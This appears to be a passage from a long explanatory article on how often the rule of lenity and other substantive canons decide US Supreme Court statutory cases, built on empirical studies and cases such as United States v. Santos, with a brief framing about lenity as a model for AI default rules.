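# How often lenity and other substantive canons decide Supreme Court cases, and whether lenity is a good model for AI default rules

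## Substantive canons, the rule of lenity and what it means to decide a case

Under the rule of lenity, which has roots in English common law, a court reads an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Lenity is one of the substantive canons, which are presumptions about statutory meaning based on a policy or a constitutional value rather than on how language works. American judges and law professors have argued for decades over whether these canons have too much power. Since the 1990s, several scholars have tried to settle part of the argument by counting. They read US Supreme Court opinions and recorded how often the justices used such a canon and, in some studies, how much weight they gave it. The justices used the canons in a minority of cases, and the canons seldom decided the outcome, with lenity doing so least often.

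That finding has some bearing on the design of AI systems. People give these systems unclear instructions, so a developer needs a default rule, meaning a standing instruction for cases that the other instructions do not settle. Lenity is one possible model, since courts have long used it similarly.

### How the Court comes to read a statute

Congress writes statutes in general terms, and people then disagree about whether the words cover a particular act. A federal trial court, called a District Court, answers first. The losing side can appeal to a regional Court of Appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The nine justices turn down most requests. They often pick questions on which the Courts of Appeals have disagreed, so the statutes they interpret tend to be hard.

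The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Construction in the Criminal Law Context* (2025), a guide for members of Congress, lays out the rough order in which courts usually interpret criminal statutes. A court begins with the disputed words and may stop there if their meaning is clear. If it is not, the court can look at neighbouring words and headings, earlier decisions, the problem that prompted the law, committee reports and other legislative history, and the practical consequences of each reading. Judges disagree about which of these to trust. Textualists look for the ordinary meaning of the enacted words and set aside what legislators intended. Purposivists give more weight to what Congress was trying to achieve.

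If at least five justices agree on both the result and the reasons, one of them writes a majority opinion, which binds the lower courts. A justice who joins it but wants to add something writes a concurring opinion, and those who would have ruled the other way dissent. Sometimes five or more justices agree on who wins but not on why. The leading opinion on the winning side is then a plurality opinion, and a justice who accepts its result but not its reasoning files an opinion "concurring in the judgment". Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), lower courts treat the narrowest ground among the winning opinions as the holding. The sentence "the Court relied on lenity" can therefore describe only four justices, when the fifth, whose vote they needed, ruled the same way for a different reason.

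### Two families of canon

Language canons are rules of thumb about how words and grammar convey meaning. One of them, *noscitur a sociis*, is the idea that the words around a word help show what it means. An ordinary reader might read a shopping list the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation*, a 2014 guide, gives the example of a tax provision on income from "exploration, discovery, or prospecting". Two companies argued that they had "discovered" their patented cameras and medicines. The Court held that "discovery", listed alongside "exploration" and "prospecting", meant finding oil and minerals.

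Courts base substantive canons on legal principles rather than English usage. Under the rule of lenity, they resolve doubts about a burglary statute in the defendant's favour because they think people deserve fair warning before punishment and that the legislature, not the judiciary, should define crimes. Other substantive canons favour Indian tribes, veterans, or state governments facing federal intrusion. Under constitutional avoidance, courts prefer a plausible reading that raises no serious constitutional doubt. Krishnakumar's *Reconsidering Substantive Canons* (2017), the main count of how the modern Court uses these rules, sorts most of them by form: general presumptions, instructions to read a class of statutes broadly or narrowly, and rules that demand a clear statement from Congress.

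For the question of how often canons decide cases, their strength matters more than their form. Suppose a judge has used every other tool and is 60 per cent confident that a statute has the broad meaning, while a canon favours the narrow one. (Judges do not work with such numbers, but they make the difference easy to see.)

- A tie-breaker applies only when every other tool leaves two readings about equally good. At 60 per cent there is no tie, or barely one, and the broad reading wins.
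- A presumption has some weight of its own, so it might tip the judge at 60 per cent and fail to at 80. Courts presume, for example, that Congress leaves judge-made law in place. Railway workers can sue over injuries "resulting in whole or in part" from their employer's negligence, and the justices once split five to four over whether those words were enough to displace the stricter common-law test of causation. The majority thought they were.
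- Under a clear-statement rule the judge rejects the broad reading at 60 per cent and at 80, because the text has to state it clearly, even if it is the more natural reading.

The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) says that a judge applying a clear-statement rule may have to settle for the second-best reading of the text. The Supreme Court came close to doing this in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had power to set emission limits based on the "best system of emission reduction", and it counted a shift from coal to cleaner power sources as such a system. The majority conceded that the definition of "system" could cover such a shift, but it ruled against the agency under the major questions doctrine, a canon that requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims extraordinary power.

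Lenity, in its usual modern formulation, is one of the weaker canons. Courts apply it only if a statute is still ambiguous after they have used the other interpretive tools, although the justices disagree about how ambiguous it must be. *The Canon Wars*, an essay on a treatise by the Yale law professor William Eskridge, argues that most canons should work in roughly this way. It calls default rules second-best guesses for use when better evidence fails, and gives the example of a soldier who receives a garbled order and cannot tell whether to attack or retreat. Soldiers in his army have a norm that only cowards fail to attack. If the colonel who drafted the order tells him it was to retreat, he would be foolish to follow the norm, which is useful to him only when he has no such evidence.

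### "Proceeds" in *United States v. Santos*

The standard modern example of lenity is the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Santos* (2008). Efrain Santos ran an illegal lottery in Indiana from the 1970s until 1994. His runners took bets, kept 15 to 25 per cent as commission, and handed the rest to collectors, including Benedicto Diaz. Santos used some of that money to pay the collectors and the winning gamblers. A jury convicted him of gambling offences and money laundering, and the judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison for the gambling and 210 for the laundering. Diaz pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money and received 108 months.

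The laundering statute made it a crime to conduct a transaction with the "proceeds" of unlawful activity, intending to promote that activity. Congress had not defined the word. Santos had laundered money each time he paid a winner if "proceeds" meant receipts, but not if it meant profits, which are what remains after such payments. A few years after the convictions, the Court of Appeals for the region adopted the profits reading in a different case, and Santos and Diaz used that decision to have their laundering convictions thrown out. The government asked for review, and the only question in the U.S. Supreme Court's notice in *United States v. Santos* (2007) was whether "proceeds" meant gross receipts or receipts less expenses.

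Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a plurality of four. He started with the ordinary meaning of "proceeds" and found that dictionaries supported both "receipts" and "profits", with any preference for "receipts" too slight to matter. Elsewhere in federal law, Congress had defined the word sometimes as receipts and sometimes as profits. In the laundering statute itself, every provision that used the word made sense either way, and neither reading produced a redundancy or an absurd result. Because the two readings were equally plausible, he wrote, "the tie must go to the defendant." Lenity therefore required the profits reading, which is always at least as favorable to a defendant as the receipts reading.

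The government replied that profits are harder to prove and that a narrow reading would frustrate the law's purpose. Scalia answered that the purpose depended on what "proceeds" meant, which was the disputed question, and that reading unclear laws to help prosecutors would reverse the rule of lenity. His second argument concerned what the defendants called the merger problem. Nearly every illegal lottery pays its winners. If those payments counted as laundering, almost anyone guilty of running an illegal lottery, which carries a maximum of five years, would also be guilty of laundering, which carries a maximum of twenty. A bank robber who paid for the getaway car out of the loot would also be guilty of laundering. Scalia saw no reason why Congress would have wanted that.

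Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the four dissenters, denied that there was a tie. He accepted that the dictionary could not settle the meaning of "proceeds", so he looked at how lawmakers use the word in money laundering laws. All fourteen states that defined it in such laws included gross receipts, as did a United Nations convention and a model act for the states. He also pointed out that a drug cartel can lose money on a shipment and still have a lot of cash to hide. Scalia responded that most of these definitions came years after the 1986 federal statute. The dates do weaken Alito's evidence about what Congress had in mind in 1986, but a judge could reasonably have found that the pattern was enough to break the tie. Whether there is a tie for lenity to break depends on how hard the judge has tried to resolve the ambiguity and on which evidence the judge is willing to consider.

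Justice John Paul Stevens cast the fifth vote but agreed with neither side about the word. He thought "proceeds" could mean different things for different crimes. Legislative history persuaded him that Congress meant gross revenues when the crime was selling contraband or running a syndicate that sold it. That history did not address stand-alone gambling businesses, and he thought the consequences of reading the word as gross revenues in those cases were so "perverse" that Congress could not have intended them. He added that lenity "may weigh in the determination". Because the plurality needed his vote, his narrower ground limited the holding. Scalia described that ground as a rule that "proceeds" means profits when no legislative history points the other way. Stevens rejected the description in a footnote and said his conclusion rested on the perverse result. Alito counted five justices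 who believed the word covered gross revenue from contraband sales. The two defendants won, but the decision gave lower courts very little guidance on charges of laundering drug money.

Congress ended the uncertainty in 2009, within a year of the government's loss in June 2008, by adding a definition of "proceeds" that includes gross receipts. This fits one of Scalia's arguments for lenity, that it puts the burden of congressional inaction on the side best able to get Congress to write a clearer law.

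### Trump card or window-dressing

Before anyone had counted systematically, most scholars thought substantive canons were powerful. Krishnakumar says the conventional view treats them as an interpretive trump card, which lets judges reject the reading that the other tools support. Textualists were thought to have a particular reason to use them. A judge who will not look at legislative history or purpose has less to go on when the text is unclear or leads to an unwelcome result. Eskridge argued that such a judge "will be sorely tempted" to use substantive canons instead, and John Manning, a textualist scholar, acknowledged that they "mitigate" the method's strict focus on conventional meaning. The phrase "escape valve" refers to this use of the canons. Eskridge also counted at least 79 different substantive canons in the Court's statutory cases between 1987 and 1994, which suggested that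 judges had plenty to choose from.

Scalia was uneasy about this too. He called substantive canons "dice-loading rules" and "a lot of trouble" for "the honest textualist", though he defended lenity and some others as conventions so old that Congress legislates with them in mind. Justice Elena Kagan was harsher in her *West Virginia* dissent, calling canons like the major questions doctrine "get-out-of-text-free cards". *The Incompatibility of Substantive Canons and Textualism* (Eidelson and Stephenson, 2023) developed the complaint into a systematic argument against three defences: that the canons are part of the background a reasonable reader brings to a statute, that they protect constitutional values, and that judges use them only to resolve ambiguity. It argues that each defence either commits textualists to positions they normally reject or gives the canons a much smaller role than they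 now have. MacPhee (2026) has since defended lenity as legitimate context for a textualist, by analogy with Justice Amy Coney Barrett's defence of the major questions doctrine.

The opposite suspicion goes back to Karl Llewellyn, a law professor who in 1950 published a long list of canons, each paired with an equally respectable canon pointing the other way. If a judge can always find a canon for either side, the canon cannot be what settles the case. Llewellyn wrote that the reading has to be sold "essentially, by means other than the use of the canon". He was attacking the belief that each text has a single correct reading, but later writers broadened his point into a charge that canons are "window-dressing" on decisions reached by other means. In 1992, in an early study of the Court's substantive canons, Eskridge and Philip Frickey similarly argued that outcomes produce canons and not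 the reverse.

If canons are trumps, they should appear often and as the main reason for the result, especially in opinions by textualists. If they are window-dressing, they should mostly appear beside other arguments that would have been enough. Counting citations cannot distinguish these views, since a judge can cite a canon as window-dressing as often as for a real reason, so Krishnakumar also recorded how much weight the justices gave the canons. She found that the canons appeared rarely and seldom decided the result.

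### Two senses of "decides"

"Decisive" can mean two things here, and only one of them is visible in an opinion. The visible one is primary reliance, Krishnakumar's code for an opinion that gives a canon as the main justification for its result. One of her examples is *Northwest Austin v. Holder* (2009), in which a Texas utility district wanted to escape a requirement to clear election changes with the federal government in advance. The Court avoided ruling on whether the requirement was constitutional by adopting what she calls a strained reading of the statute, under which the district could apply for an exemption. An opinion counts only if it invokes the canon, meaning that it cites the canon to support the reading it adopts. In *Barber v. Thomas* (2010), the dissent invoked lenity, but the majority discussed it only to say that the statute was unambiguous, so she did not code the majority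 opinion as relying on a substantive canon. Other readers can check her coding against the same opinions.

A canon has counterfactual effect when the outcome would have been different without it. Eidelson and Stephenson have this sense in mind when they write that a canon which "does any work" must lead a court away from the result it would have reached on the language alone. Judges do not record in their opinions whether a canon had this effect, because they write to justify one result and have no reason to decide the case again without the canon. Krishnakumar likewise says that her data show how justices justify their readings in public, and she does not claim to have found their true motives.

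A justice may rest an opinion on lenity when she would have ruled for the defendant anyway. Lenity may also influence a justice who never mentions it, by leading her to find the narrow reading "clear" a little sooner than she otherwise would. Johnson (2024), in *Ad Hoc Constructions of Penal Statutes*, reports that over ten terms the Court tended to read criminal statutes narrowly without ever firmly relying on lenity. That pattern would fit this kind of unstated influence, but it would equally fit justices who disliked the prosecutions for other reasons.

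The 2026 dispute over presidential tariffs, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, shows the difference within one case. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), three justices relied partly on the major questions doctrine in ruling for the challengers, and three more concurred in the judgment without it. Kagan, one of the latter three, wrote in a passage quoted by SCOTUSblog that she needed "no major-questions thumb on the interpretive scales". She would have voted the same way if the doctrine did not exist. We can only guess how the three who used it would have voted.

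*Santos* has the same gap. Four justices relied primarily on lenity. Stevens did not, and his vote may have been the one that changed. In June 2008, The New York Times inferred from how the Court distributes its opinions that Alito had started with a majority and lost it, probably because Stevens switched sides. Without the rule of lenity, Stevens would most likely still have voted for the defendants because of the perverse result. Scalia and the three who joined him might have settled on "profits" because of the merger problem alone. If even one of them had voted the other way without lenity, Santos and Diaz would have faced a return to prison, and the opinions don't settle whether any of them would have done so.

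## How often the Supreme Court invokes substantive canons and how much weight it gives them

Krishnakumar recorded the reasons justices gave in their opinions in the Supreme Court's statutory cases over six and a half years. The justices used a substantive canon in about one opinion in seven, and made one the main justification for their reading of the statute in about one opinion in 24. Because opinions show the reasons justices chose to give, these figures can't show how the justices would have voted without a canon.

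### How she chose and read the opinions

Krishnakumar's study covers cases from 31 January 2006, the day Alito joined the Court, to the end of the 2011 term, which ran from October 2011 to mid-2012. She stopped there only because the reading took a long time. She included any case in which the Court's opinion discussed the meaning of a federal statute at some length, even if it then turned to a constitutional question. She left out cases about the federal rules of procedure and evidence because judges draft those rules, so tools like legislative history are either missing or work differently.

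This gave her 296 cases. No justice dissented in 138 of them, and the justices divided in the other 158. Justices often write separately, so she had 603 opinions to read: 296 majority or plurality opinions, 172 dissents, 115 concurrences, and 20 opinions concurring in part and dissenting in part.

Krishnakumar and at least one research assistant separately read each opinion and recorded which of 14 interpretive tools its author had used. If they disagreed, she reviewed the case again and made the final decision. A second reader catches oversights, but the article doesn't report how often the readers disagreed, so it is unclear how many entries depended on her judgment. It does list every case with a substantive canon and her code for each opinion.

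She counted a canon if the author relied on it, even as a minor extra argument. She therefore counted lenity in *Reynolds v. United States* (2012), where the question was whether sex offenders convicted before a registration law took effect had to register before the attorney general said so. The majority relied mainly on the natural meaning of the text and mentioned lenity in a single parenthesis. She left out canons that an author raised only to reject, like lenity in the *Barber* majority, and arguments that an author merely reported. These exclusions make sense for studying what supported the result, but they mean that her figures do not show how often a party asked the Court to apply a canon and failed.

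The totals also depend on what counts as a substantive canon. Krishnakumar treated deference to government agencies as a separate tool, though some scholars call it a substantive canon. She also found that a casebook co-written by Eskridge and Frickey listed eight canons from the same terms that she had not counted. Adding one opinion for each would raise her overall rate only from 14.4 to 15.8 per cent. Including agency deference might have made a bigger difference, but her tables leave it out.

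### Passing, some and primary reliance

Krishnakumar sorted the opinions that used a canon into three levels of reliance, from lowest to highest: passing, some, and primary. She coded "passing reliance" if the author barely mentioned the canon or added it as a fallback for a reading already reached by other means. She coded "some reliance" if the author did more than mention the canon but had a different main justification.

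- *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008) was about whether the penalties in the Clean Water Act prevented courts from awarding punitive damages for an oil spill at sea. The majority held that they did not, mainly because of the text. It also noted, in a parenthesis, the rule that Congress must speak clearly to displace a common-law principle. She coded this as passing reliance.
- In *Begay v. United States* (2008), the Court held that drunk driving was not a "violent felony" under a law that lengthens sentences for repeat offenders. Scalia agreed with the result but wrote separately. He used the text, a dictionary and the rest of the statute to work out a test, which was whether the crime posed at least as serious a risk of physical injury as burglary. Drunk driving could not clearly be said to pass, he wrote, so lenity required him to rule for the defendant. She coded this as some reliance.
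- *Northwest Austin*, the case of the Texas utility district that wanted an exemption, is her example of primary reliance.

The top two levels are sometimes hard to separate. In *Begay*, Scalia took his test from the text but used lenity to decide what the test meant for drunk driving, and another reader might call that the decisive step. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Court had to decide whether a federal ban on one abortion procedure also covered a more common one. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, first pointed to many places where Congress had worded the ban more precisely than a Nebraska law the Court had struck down. He then added that constitutional avoidance "extinguishes any lingering doubt". Krishnakumar coded that as primary reliance, although it looks a lot like a fallback argument.

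Such disagreements would not change the overall picture. She found primary reliance in 25 opinions. Five more would have made the share 5.0 per cent of all the opinions, and five fewer would have made it 3.3 per cent.

### How often the canons appeared

The table gives her rates for the main tools. The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because most authors used several tools in the same opinion. The "whole-act rule" in the fourth row means reading a provision in light of the rest of the statute.

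| Tool | All opinions (603) | Majority and plurality opinions (296) | Dissents (172) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supreme Court precedent | 52.6% | 62.5% | 48.3% |
| Text or plain meaning | 44.8% | 54.1% | 39.0% |
| Practical consequences | 33.7% | 34.5% | 44.2% |
| Language canons and whole-act rule | 32.3% | 67.9% | 25.0% |
| Purpose | 26.0% | 28.0% | 32.0% |
| Legislative history | 25.0% | 27.0% | 30.8% |
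| Substantive canons | 14.4% | 15.5% | 18.0% |
| Common law | 11.4% | 15.2% | 6.4% |

Substantive canons came up less often than every other tool in Krishnakumar's tables except the common law. The justices cited their own earlier decisions more than three times as often as they cited substantive canons. Scholars had written a great deal about substantive canons and very little about how the Court uses its precedents to interpret statutes, and Krishnakumar thinks those priorities should be reversed.

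Two of the figures for majority opinions need correcting. The 67.9 per cent for language canons would be 201 majority opinions, but her overall rate of 32.3 per cent comes to only about 195 opinions of all kinds. The overall rate is safer to use because it fits her figures for the individual justices. For substantive canons, 15.5 per cent would be about 46 majority opinions, but her reliance table and appendix both list 49, and the total of 87 opinions adds up only with 49. The true rate for majority opinions is therefore probably 16.6 per cent.

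Counting cases instead of opinions changes the result more than either of these slips. Concurrences pull down the average across opinions, because they made up about a fifth of the sample and justices invoked a substantive canon in only 5.2 per cent of them. Her appendix shows that at least one justice invoked a substantive canon in 77 of the 296 cases (26 per cent).

A low rate could also mean that a suitable canon was seldom available. Almost any statute has neighbouring words or provisions that a judge can compare, but the canon that favours veterans applies only to statutes about veterans. Krishnakumar suggests this as one reason language canons were more common. Her 14.4 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often the justices used a substantive canon when one was available.

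### How much weight the justices gave them

Krishnakumar's coding of the 87 opinions that invoked a substantive canon came out as follows.

| Type of opinion | Passing | Some | Primary | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority or plurality | 15 | 16 | 18 | 49 |
| Dissent | 16 | 11 | 4 | 31 |
| Concurrence | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Part concurrence, part dissent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 34 | 28 | 25 | 87 |

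In 62 of the 87 opinions that invoked a canon (71 per cent), it was a passing or secondary argument. The other 25 relied on it primarily; they make up 29 per cent of the 87 and 4.1 per cent of all 603 opinions. *Academic highlight* (2018), Krishnakumar's summary for SCOTUSblog, also puts the latter share at "roughly 4 percent".

That figure includes dissents, which decide nothing. For the question of how often a canon carries a case, it is better to look only at majority and plurality opinions. Of these, 18 out of 296 relied primarily on a substantive canon, or 6.1 per cent, which is about one case in 16. (The appendix marks only 17, but it has two part-concurring opinions with primary reliance where the table has one, so she probably put one opinion in different columns.)

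Krishnakumar writes that the canons rarely determined the outcome even when the justices invoked them. That fits the 87 opinions as a whole, but it fits the majority and plurality opinions less well. When those opinions invoked a substantive canon, it was the main justification 37 per cent of the time. Dissenters invoked the canons at a slightly higher rate but relied primarily on them in only 13 per cent of the dissents that invoked them. Dissenters may be more willing to add every argument that could help because they don't need to keep five votes, although the data provide no test of that explanation.

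These results partly support both sides of the dispute over whether the canons are trumps or window-dressing. Krishnakumar thinks they lend some support to Llewellyn's sceptical view, because most of the references only supplemented other arguments. In 62 of the 87 opinions (by coincidence the same number as before), the justices used the canon alongside the text, a language canon or another statute. But 18 majority opinions in six and a half years is nearly three a year, and some of those were among the most important cases of the period, including one that upheld most of the Affordable Care Act. She accepts that a canon can be powerful in the few cases where the Court relies on it. She also mentions the concern that rare use might be worse than regular use, since Congress gets less warning of a rule that the justices apply only occasionally.

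### Scalia, Thomas and the escape valve

Textualists did not use substantive canons more than their colleagues did, contrary to the usual theory that they need canons as an escape valve. Scalia invoked a substantive canon in nine of the 82 opinions he wrote (11.0 per cent), and Justice Clarence Thomas did so in nine of 77 (11.7 per cent). The highest rates belonged to Stevens (25.0 per cent), Chief Justice John Roberts (22.0 per cent) and Justice Sonia Sotomayor (17.6 per cent). Stevens and Sotomayor regularly consulted legislative history, so on the usual theory they should have needed canons least. Scalia relied primarily on a substantive canon in only three opinions, one of which was *Santos*.

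It is safer to conclude that textualists showed no special fondness for the canons than that they used them less than other judges. Krishnakumar tested the differences between justices and found statistically significant ones for text, practical consequences, purpose, intent and legislative history, but not for substantive canons. Each justice wrote so few opinions with a canon that the gap between Scalia and Stevens could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is still enough to cast doubt on the usual theory.

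She then examined the 65 opinions by Scalia and Thomas that did not appeal to text or plain meaning. The two justices relied on Supreme Court precedent in 31 of these, on practical consequences in 11, and on a substantive canon in seven. Across the whole Court, 333 opinions did not cite text or plain meaning. Of these, 54 per cent cited precedent and 13 per cent cited a substantive canon. She argues that if textualists have a way around the text, it is probably precedent, followed by practical consequences. Relying on precedent leaves textualists with a different problem, because precedents, like substantive canons, are made by judges rather than Congress.

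Her test of the escape valve is indirect, though, because a judge who dislikes where the text leads may still say that the text supports him and use a canon to support that claim. Krishnakumar would have coded that opinion as citing text, so it would not be among the 65. Canons appeared in about 16 per cent of the opinions that cited text, a slightly higher share than in those that did not.

### Liberal and conservative results

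Another common charge is that judges use substantive canons to get the policies they want. To test it, Krishnakumar compared the political direction of each opinion with the usual leanings of the justice who wrote it. To avoid labeling the outcomes herself, she took the labels "liberal" and "conservative" from political scientist Harold Spaeth's widely used database of Supreme Court cases. A dissent from a liberal ruling counts as conservative.

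Of the nine opinions in which Scalia invoked a substantive canon, five supported a liberal result and four a conservative one. Thomas had the same split. Roberts supported a liberal result in six of nine opinions. Alito did so in four of eight, with three supporting a conservative result and one having no clear direction. Among the conservatives, only Kennedy supported conservative results more often than liberal ones, in five of his seven opinions. Among the liberals, all nine of Justice Stephen Breyer's opinions and eight of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's nine supported liberal results, but four of Sotomayor's six supported conservative ones.

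She also counted opinions that a justice had merely joined, which gives larger numbers.

| Justice | Conservative result | Liberal result | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalia | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| Thomas | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| Roberts | 19 | 24 | 1 |
| Kennedy | 23 | 27 | 1 |
| Alito | 26 | 14 | 1 |
| Ginsburg | 16 | 35 | 2 |
| Breyer | 13 | 30 | 2 |
| Stevens | 11 | 28 | 2 |

Krishnakumar calls the conservatives' figures "stunning" and thinks the canons may have constrained those justices at least mildly. The figures count against the simplest charge, that conservatives use a canon whenever they want a conservative result. They are weaker evidence of constraint, because conservative justices also reach liberal results in cases where nobody mentions a canon. She does not report how often this happens, so we cannot tell whether the canons made any difference. Scalia's even split also depends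 heavily on lenity. Four of his five liberal results came in opinions that invoked it, and a vote for a criminal defendant counts as liberal. He had long defended lenity in principle, so his opinions may reflect that view rather than any general effect of substantive canons.

### The workplace cases

Krishnakumar warns that her percentages come from one period and the same 11 justices, so readers should look at the patterns rather than the exact numbers. An older study, Brudney and Ditslear's *Canons of Construction and the Elusive Quest for Neutral Reasoning* (2005), gives some idea of whether those years were unusual. It examined how the Court used canons in more than 600 workplace law cases over 34 years. Brudney and Ditslear recorded ten interpretive tools, used regressions to relate them to periods, subjects and individual justices, and then read selected opinions closely.

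Krishnakumar reports that the rate for substantive canons in the workplace cases was 8.3 per cent under Chief Justice Burger (1969 to 1986) and 15.6 per cent under his successor, Chief Justice Rehnquist. Her own figure for the Roberts Court is 14.4 per cent, which she describes as a slight decline. But the 15.6 per cent is, by her description, a share of cases, while her own figure is a share of opinions. Her corrected rate for majority opinions, 16.6 per cent, may be the closer match, and on that basis the rate did not fall. The subject matter also differs, so the comparison can show at most that low rates were not unique to the Roberts Court.

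The Court's use of legislative history changed much more, falling from 46.6 per cent on the Burger Court to 27.7 on the Rehnquist Court and 25.0 on the Roberts Court. Substantive canons can have replaced only a small part of it, because they gained 6.1 percentage points between the Burger and Roberts Courts while legislative history lost 21.6. Some scholars had feared that the canons were taking the place of legislative history as conservatives gained control. Of the 11 justices in Krishnakumar's sample, all except Scalia, Thomas and Roberts still cited legislative history more often than substantive canons.

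In ten of the 148 closely divided cases that Brudney and Ditslear studied, the majority relied on a substantive canon and ignored legislative history, while the dissent used legislative history to argue for the other side. In nine of those ten, the majority reached a conservative result and the dissent wanted a liberal one. Because legislative history is evidence of what members of Congress were trying to do, and judges made the canons, the majority seemed to Brudney and Ditslear to be using its own rules to get around what Congress wanted. They concluded that canons were helping to produce "a judicially desired set of policies" in these cases.

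*Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), from Krishnakumar's sample, shows what they had in mind. Under a federal law on the education of children with disabilities, parents who win a dispute with their school district can recover "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". The parents in this case also wanted the district to pay for an expert who had helped them. A report from the committee that settled the final text of the bill said that the phrase was meant to include expert witnesses' fees. The majority still ruled against the parents, relying on a clear-statement rule that requires Congress to set out "unambiguously" any conditions it attaches to money for the states. Krishnakumar agrees that the Court used a canon to override what Congress had clearly said it intended.

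She replies that such cases are rare. She looked for the same pattern with a conservative result and found four examples among 158 divided cases. Comparing this with Brudney and Ditslear's nine out of 148 overstates the drop, because they counted only closely divided cases. She had 60 of those, and the winning side had fewer than six votes in only two of her four examples. Two out of 60 is 3 per cent, against their 6 per cent, and with so few cases that difference could easily be chance.

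The nine-out-of-ten figure is also less damning than it first appears. When a conservative-majority Court splits along the usual lines, the result will normally be conservative and the dissent liberal, whatever tools either side uses. Liberal justices also cited legislative history more often. To show that the majority chose canons in order to reach the result, one would need to know how often closely divided cases without canons also came out conservative. But the small numbers do not refute Brudney and Ditslear, who were describing a particular subset of cases. A court could misuse canons in a few hard-fought cases while using them harmlessly, or not at all, in the rest.

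Krishnakumar also answers that the Court often used substantive canons to support what Congress wanted. Her main example is *Skilling v. United States* (2010). For decades, lower courts had allowed prosecutors to use the mail and wire fraud laws against people who deprived the public of "honest services", typically by taking bribes or kickbacks. The Supreme Court stopped this in 1987, and Congress quickly passed a law to restore it. Jeffrey Skilling, an executive at the energy company Enron, argued that the new law was unconstitutionally vague. The majority saw some merit in his argument but used a canon to save the law, reading it to cover only bribes and kickbacks, which did not include what he had done. This reading kept most of what Congress had tried to restore.

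She picked these examples herself and says there are others on the opposite side. Her standard is also generous, since she asked whether the justices were trying to follow Congress's intent, not whether they got it right. By that standard, she found that 15 of the 87 opinions arguably used a canon to defeat what Congress wanted. Most of the 15 gave the canon only a secondary or passing role. In her appendix, she codes just three as relying on it primarily: *Arlington*, *Santos*, and a case about tax exemptions in bankruptcy.

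## The record of lenity in Supreme Court criminal cases since 1984

Lenity applies only to laws that punish people. Most of the 296 cases in Krishnakumar's study were about other subjects, such as bankruptcy, patents and voting, so no justice could have used lenity in them. Counts limited to criminal cases are a fairer test of how often justices use it. Justices cited lenity in about a quarter of those cases, often in dissent, and a majority almost never based its decision on it.

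### From 1984 to 2009

The longest count, from a casebook by Eskridge, Frickey and Elizabeth Garrett, covers 1984 to 2006. Blackman (2009), in *Rule of Lenity on the Roberts Court similar to Usage on Roberts Court*, quotes Krishnakumar's summary of it. The Court cited lenity in just over a quarter of its cases interpreting criminal statutes, and it accepted the government's reading in over 60 per cent "of those cases". That phrase could mean all the criminal cases or only the ones that cited lenity. Krishnakumar probably meant all the criminal cases, because she went on to compare the 60 per cent with a figure for all criminal cases. Her summary doesn't separate majority opinions from dissents, so the quarter may include many cases in which the lenity argument lost.

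Krishnakumar then counted the early cases of the Roberts Court, from February 2006 to June 2009. The Court interpreted a criminal statute in 25 cases and adopted a reading that favoured the defendant in 14 of them (56 per cent). Lenity came up in six of the 25 (24 per cent), which is close to the casebook's figure, but no majority opinion used it to support its reading. In four of the six, only dissenters used it, and in another only a concurrence did. In the sixth, *Santos*, both Scalia's plurality and Stevens's concurrence used it.

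Scalia and Stevens were the justices most likely to use the rule. Alito and Kennedy had not joined any opinion that invoked it, although Kennedy invoked it the following year in his *Barber* dissent.

### Twelve opinions between 2006 and 2012

Krishnakumar's 2017 article extends the record by three years. In the text, she counts eleven opinions that relied on lenity, making lenity the second most common substantive canon after constitutional avoidance, with sixteen. Her appendix lists twelve lenity opinions, in ten cases. The extra one is probably the majority opinion in *Skilling*, the Enron case, which invoked both canons. She seems to have counted it only under avoidance in the text.

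| Case | Opinion that invoked lenity | Weight | Result for the defendant or prisoner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *James* (2007) | Scalia, dissent | Passing | Lost |
| *Begay* (2008) | Scalia, concurrence | Some | Won |
| *Rodriquez* (2008) | Souter, dissent | Some | Lost |
| *Santos* (2008) | Scalia, plurality | Primary | Won |
| *Santos* (2008) | Stevens, concurrence | Passing | Won |
| *Dean* (2009) | Breyer, dissent | Some | Lost |
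| *Dean* (2009) | Stevens, dissent | Passing | Lost |
| *Hayes* (2009) | Roberts, dissent | Passing | Lost |
| *Barber* (2010) | Kennedy, dissent | Some | Lost |
| *Skilling* (2010) | Ginsburg, majority | Primary | Won |
| *Fowler* (2011) | Scalia, concurrence | Passing | Won |
| *Reynolds* (2012) | Breyer, majority | Passing | Won |

The first six cases in the table are the six she found in 2009, so her two counts agree where they overlap. Half of the twelve opinions are dissents, and only three are majority or plurality opinions, about 1 per cent of the 296 cases in her study.

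She coded two opinions as relying primarily on a canon, but *Skilling* is a doubtful example of reliance on lenity. She gave each opinion a single code rather than coding each canon separately, and the Court used the avoidance canon to save the honest-services law in *Skilling*. An undated article from the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal group, also leaves out *Skilling*. By its count, justices had mentioned lenity fewer than a dozen times since the 2006–07 term, and the rule had broken a tie only in *Santos*.

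In *Santos*, only four justices relied mainly on lenity, so no majority of the Court rested a decision mainly on it between February 2006 and mid-2012. Of the sixteen opinions that used the avoidance canon, by contrast, Krishnakumar coded seven as relying primarily on it.

Krishnakumar's "passing" code reflects how much a reading depends on the canon, not how firmly the author states it, so the code can look harsh. In *Hayes*, the majority held that a ban on gun ownership for people convicted of domestic violence covered a man convicted of ordinary battery against his wife. Roberts disagreed, and a Marquette Law School blog post quotes his conclusion that "This is a textbook case for application of the rule of lenity." His use of the canon was coded as passing despite that strong wording. Stevens's concurrence in *Santos* is a clearer example of a passing reference, because he mentioned lenity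 only in the last few sentences, noting that his conclusion "dovetails with what common sense and the rule of lenity would require".

### How often the Court had the chance

Johnson read the briefs and the transcripts of oral argument as well as the opinions, so he could also count the cases in which someone raised lenity. He took every case from the 2013 Term to the 2022 Term, which ended in mid-2023, in which the Court interpreted a penal statute. There were 43, nearly 7 per cent of the cases that the Court decided after full briefing and argument. (Neither he nor Krishnakumar covers the 2012 Term, which fell between their two studies.)

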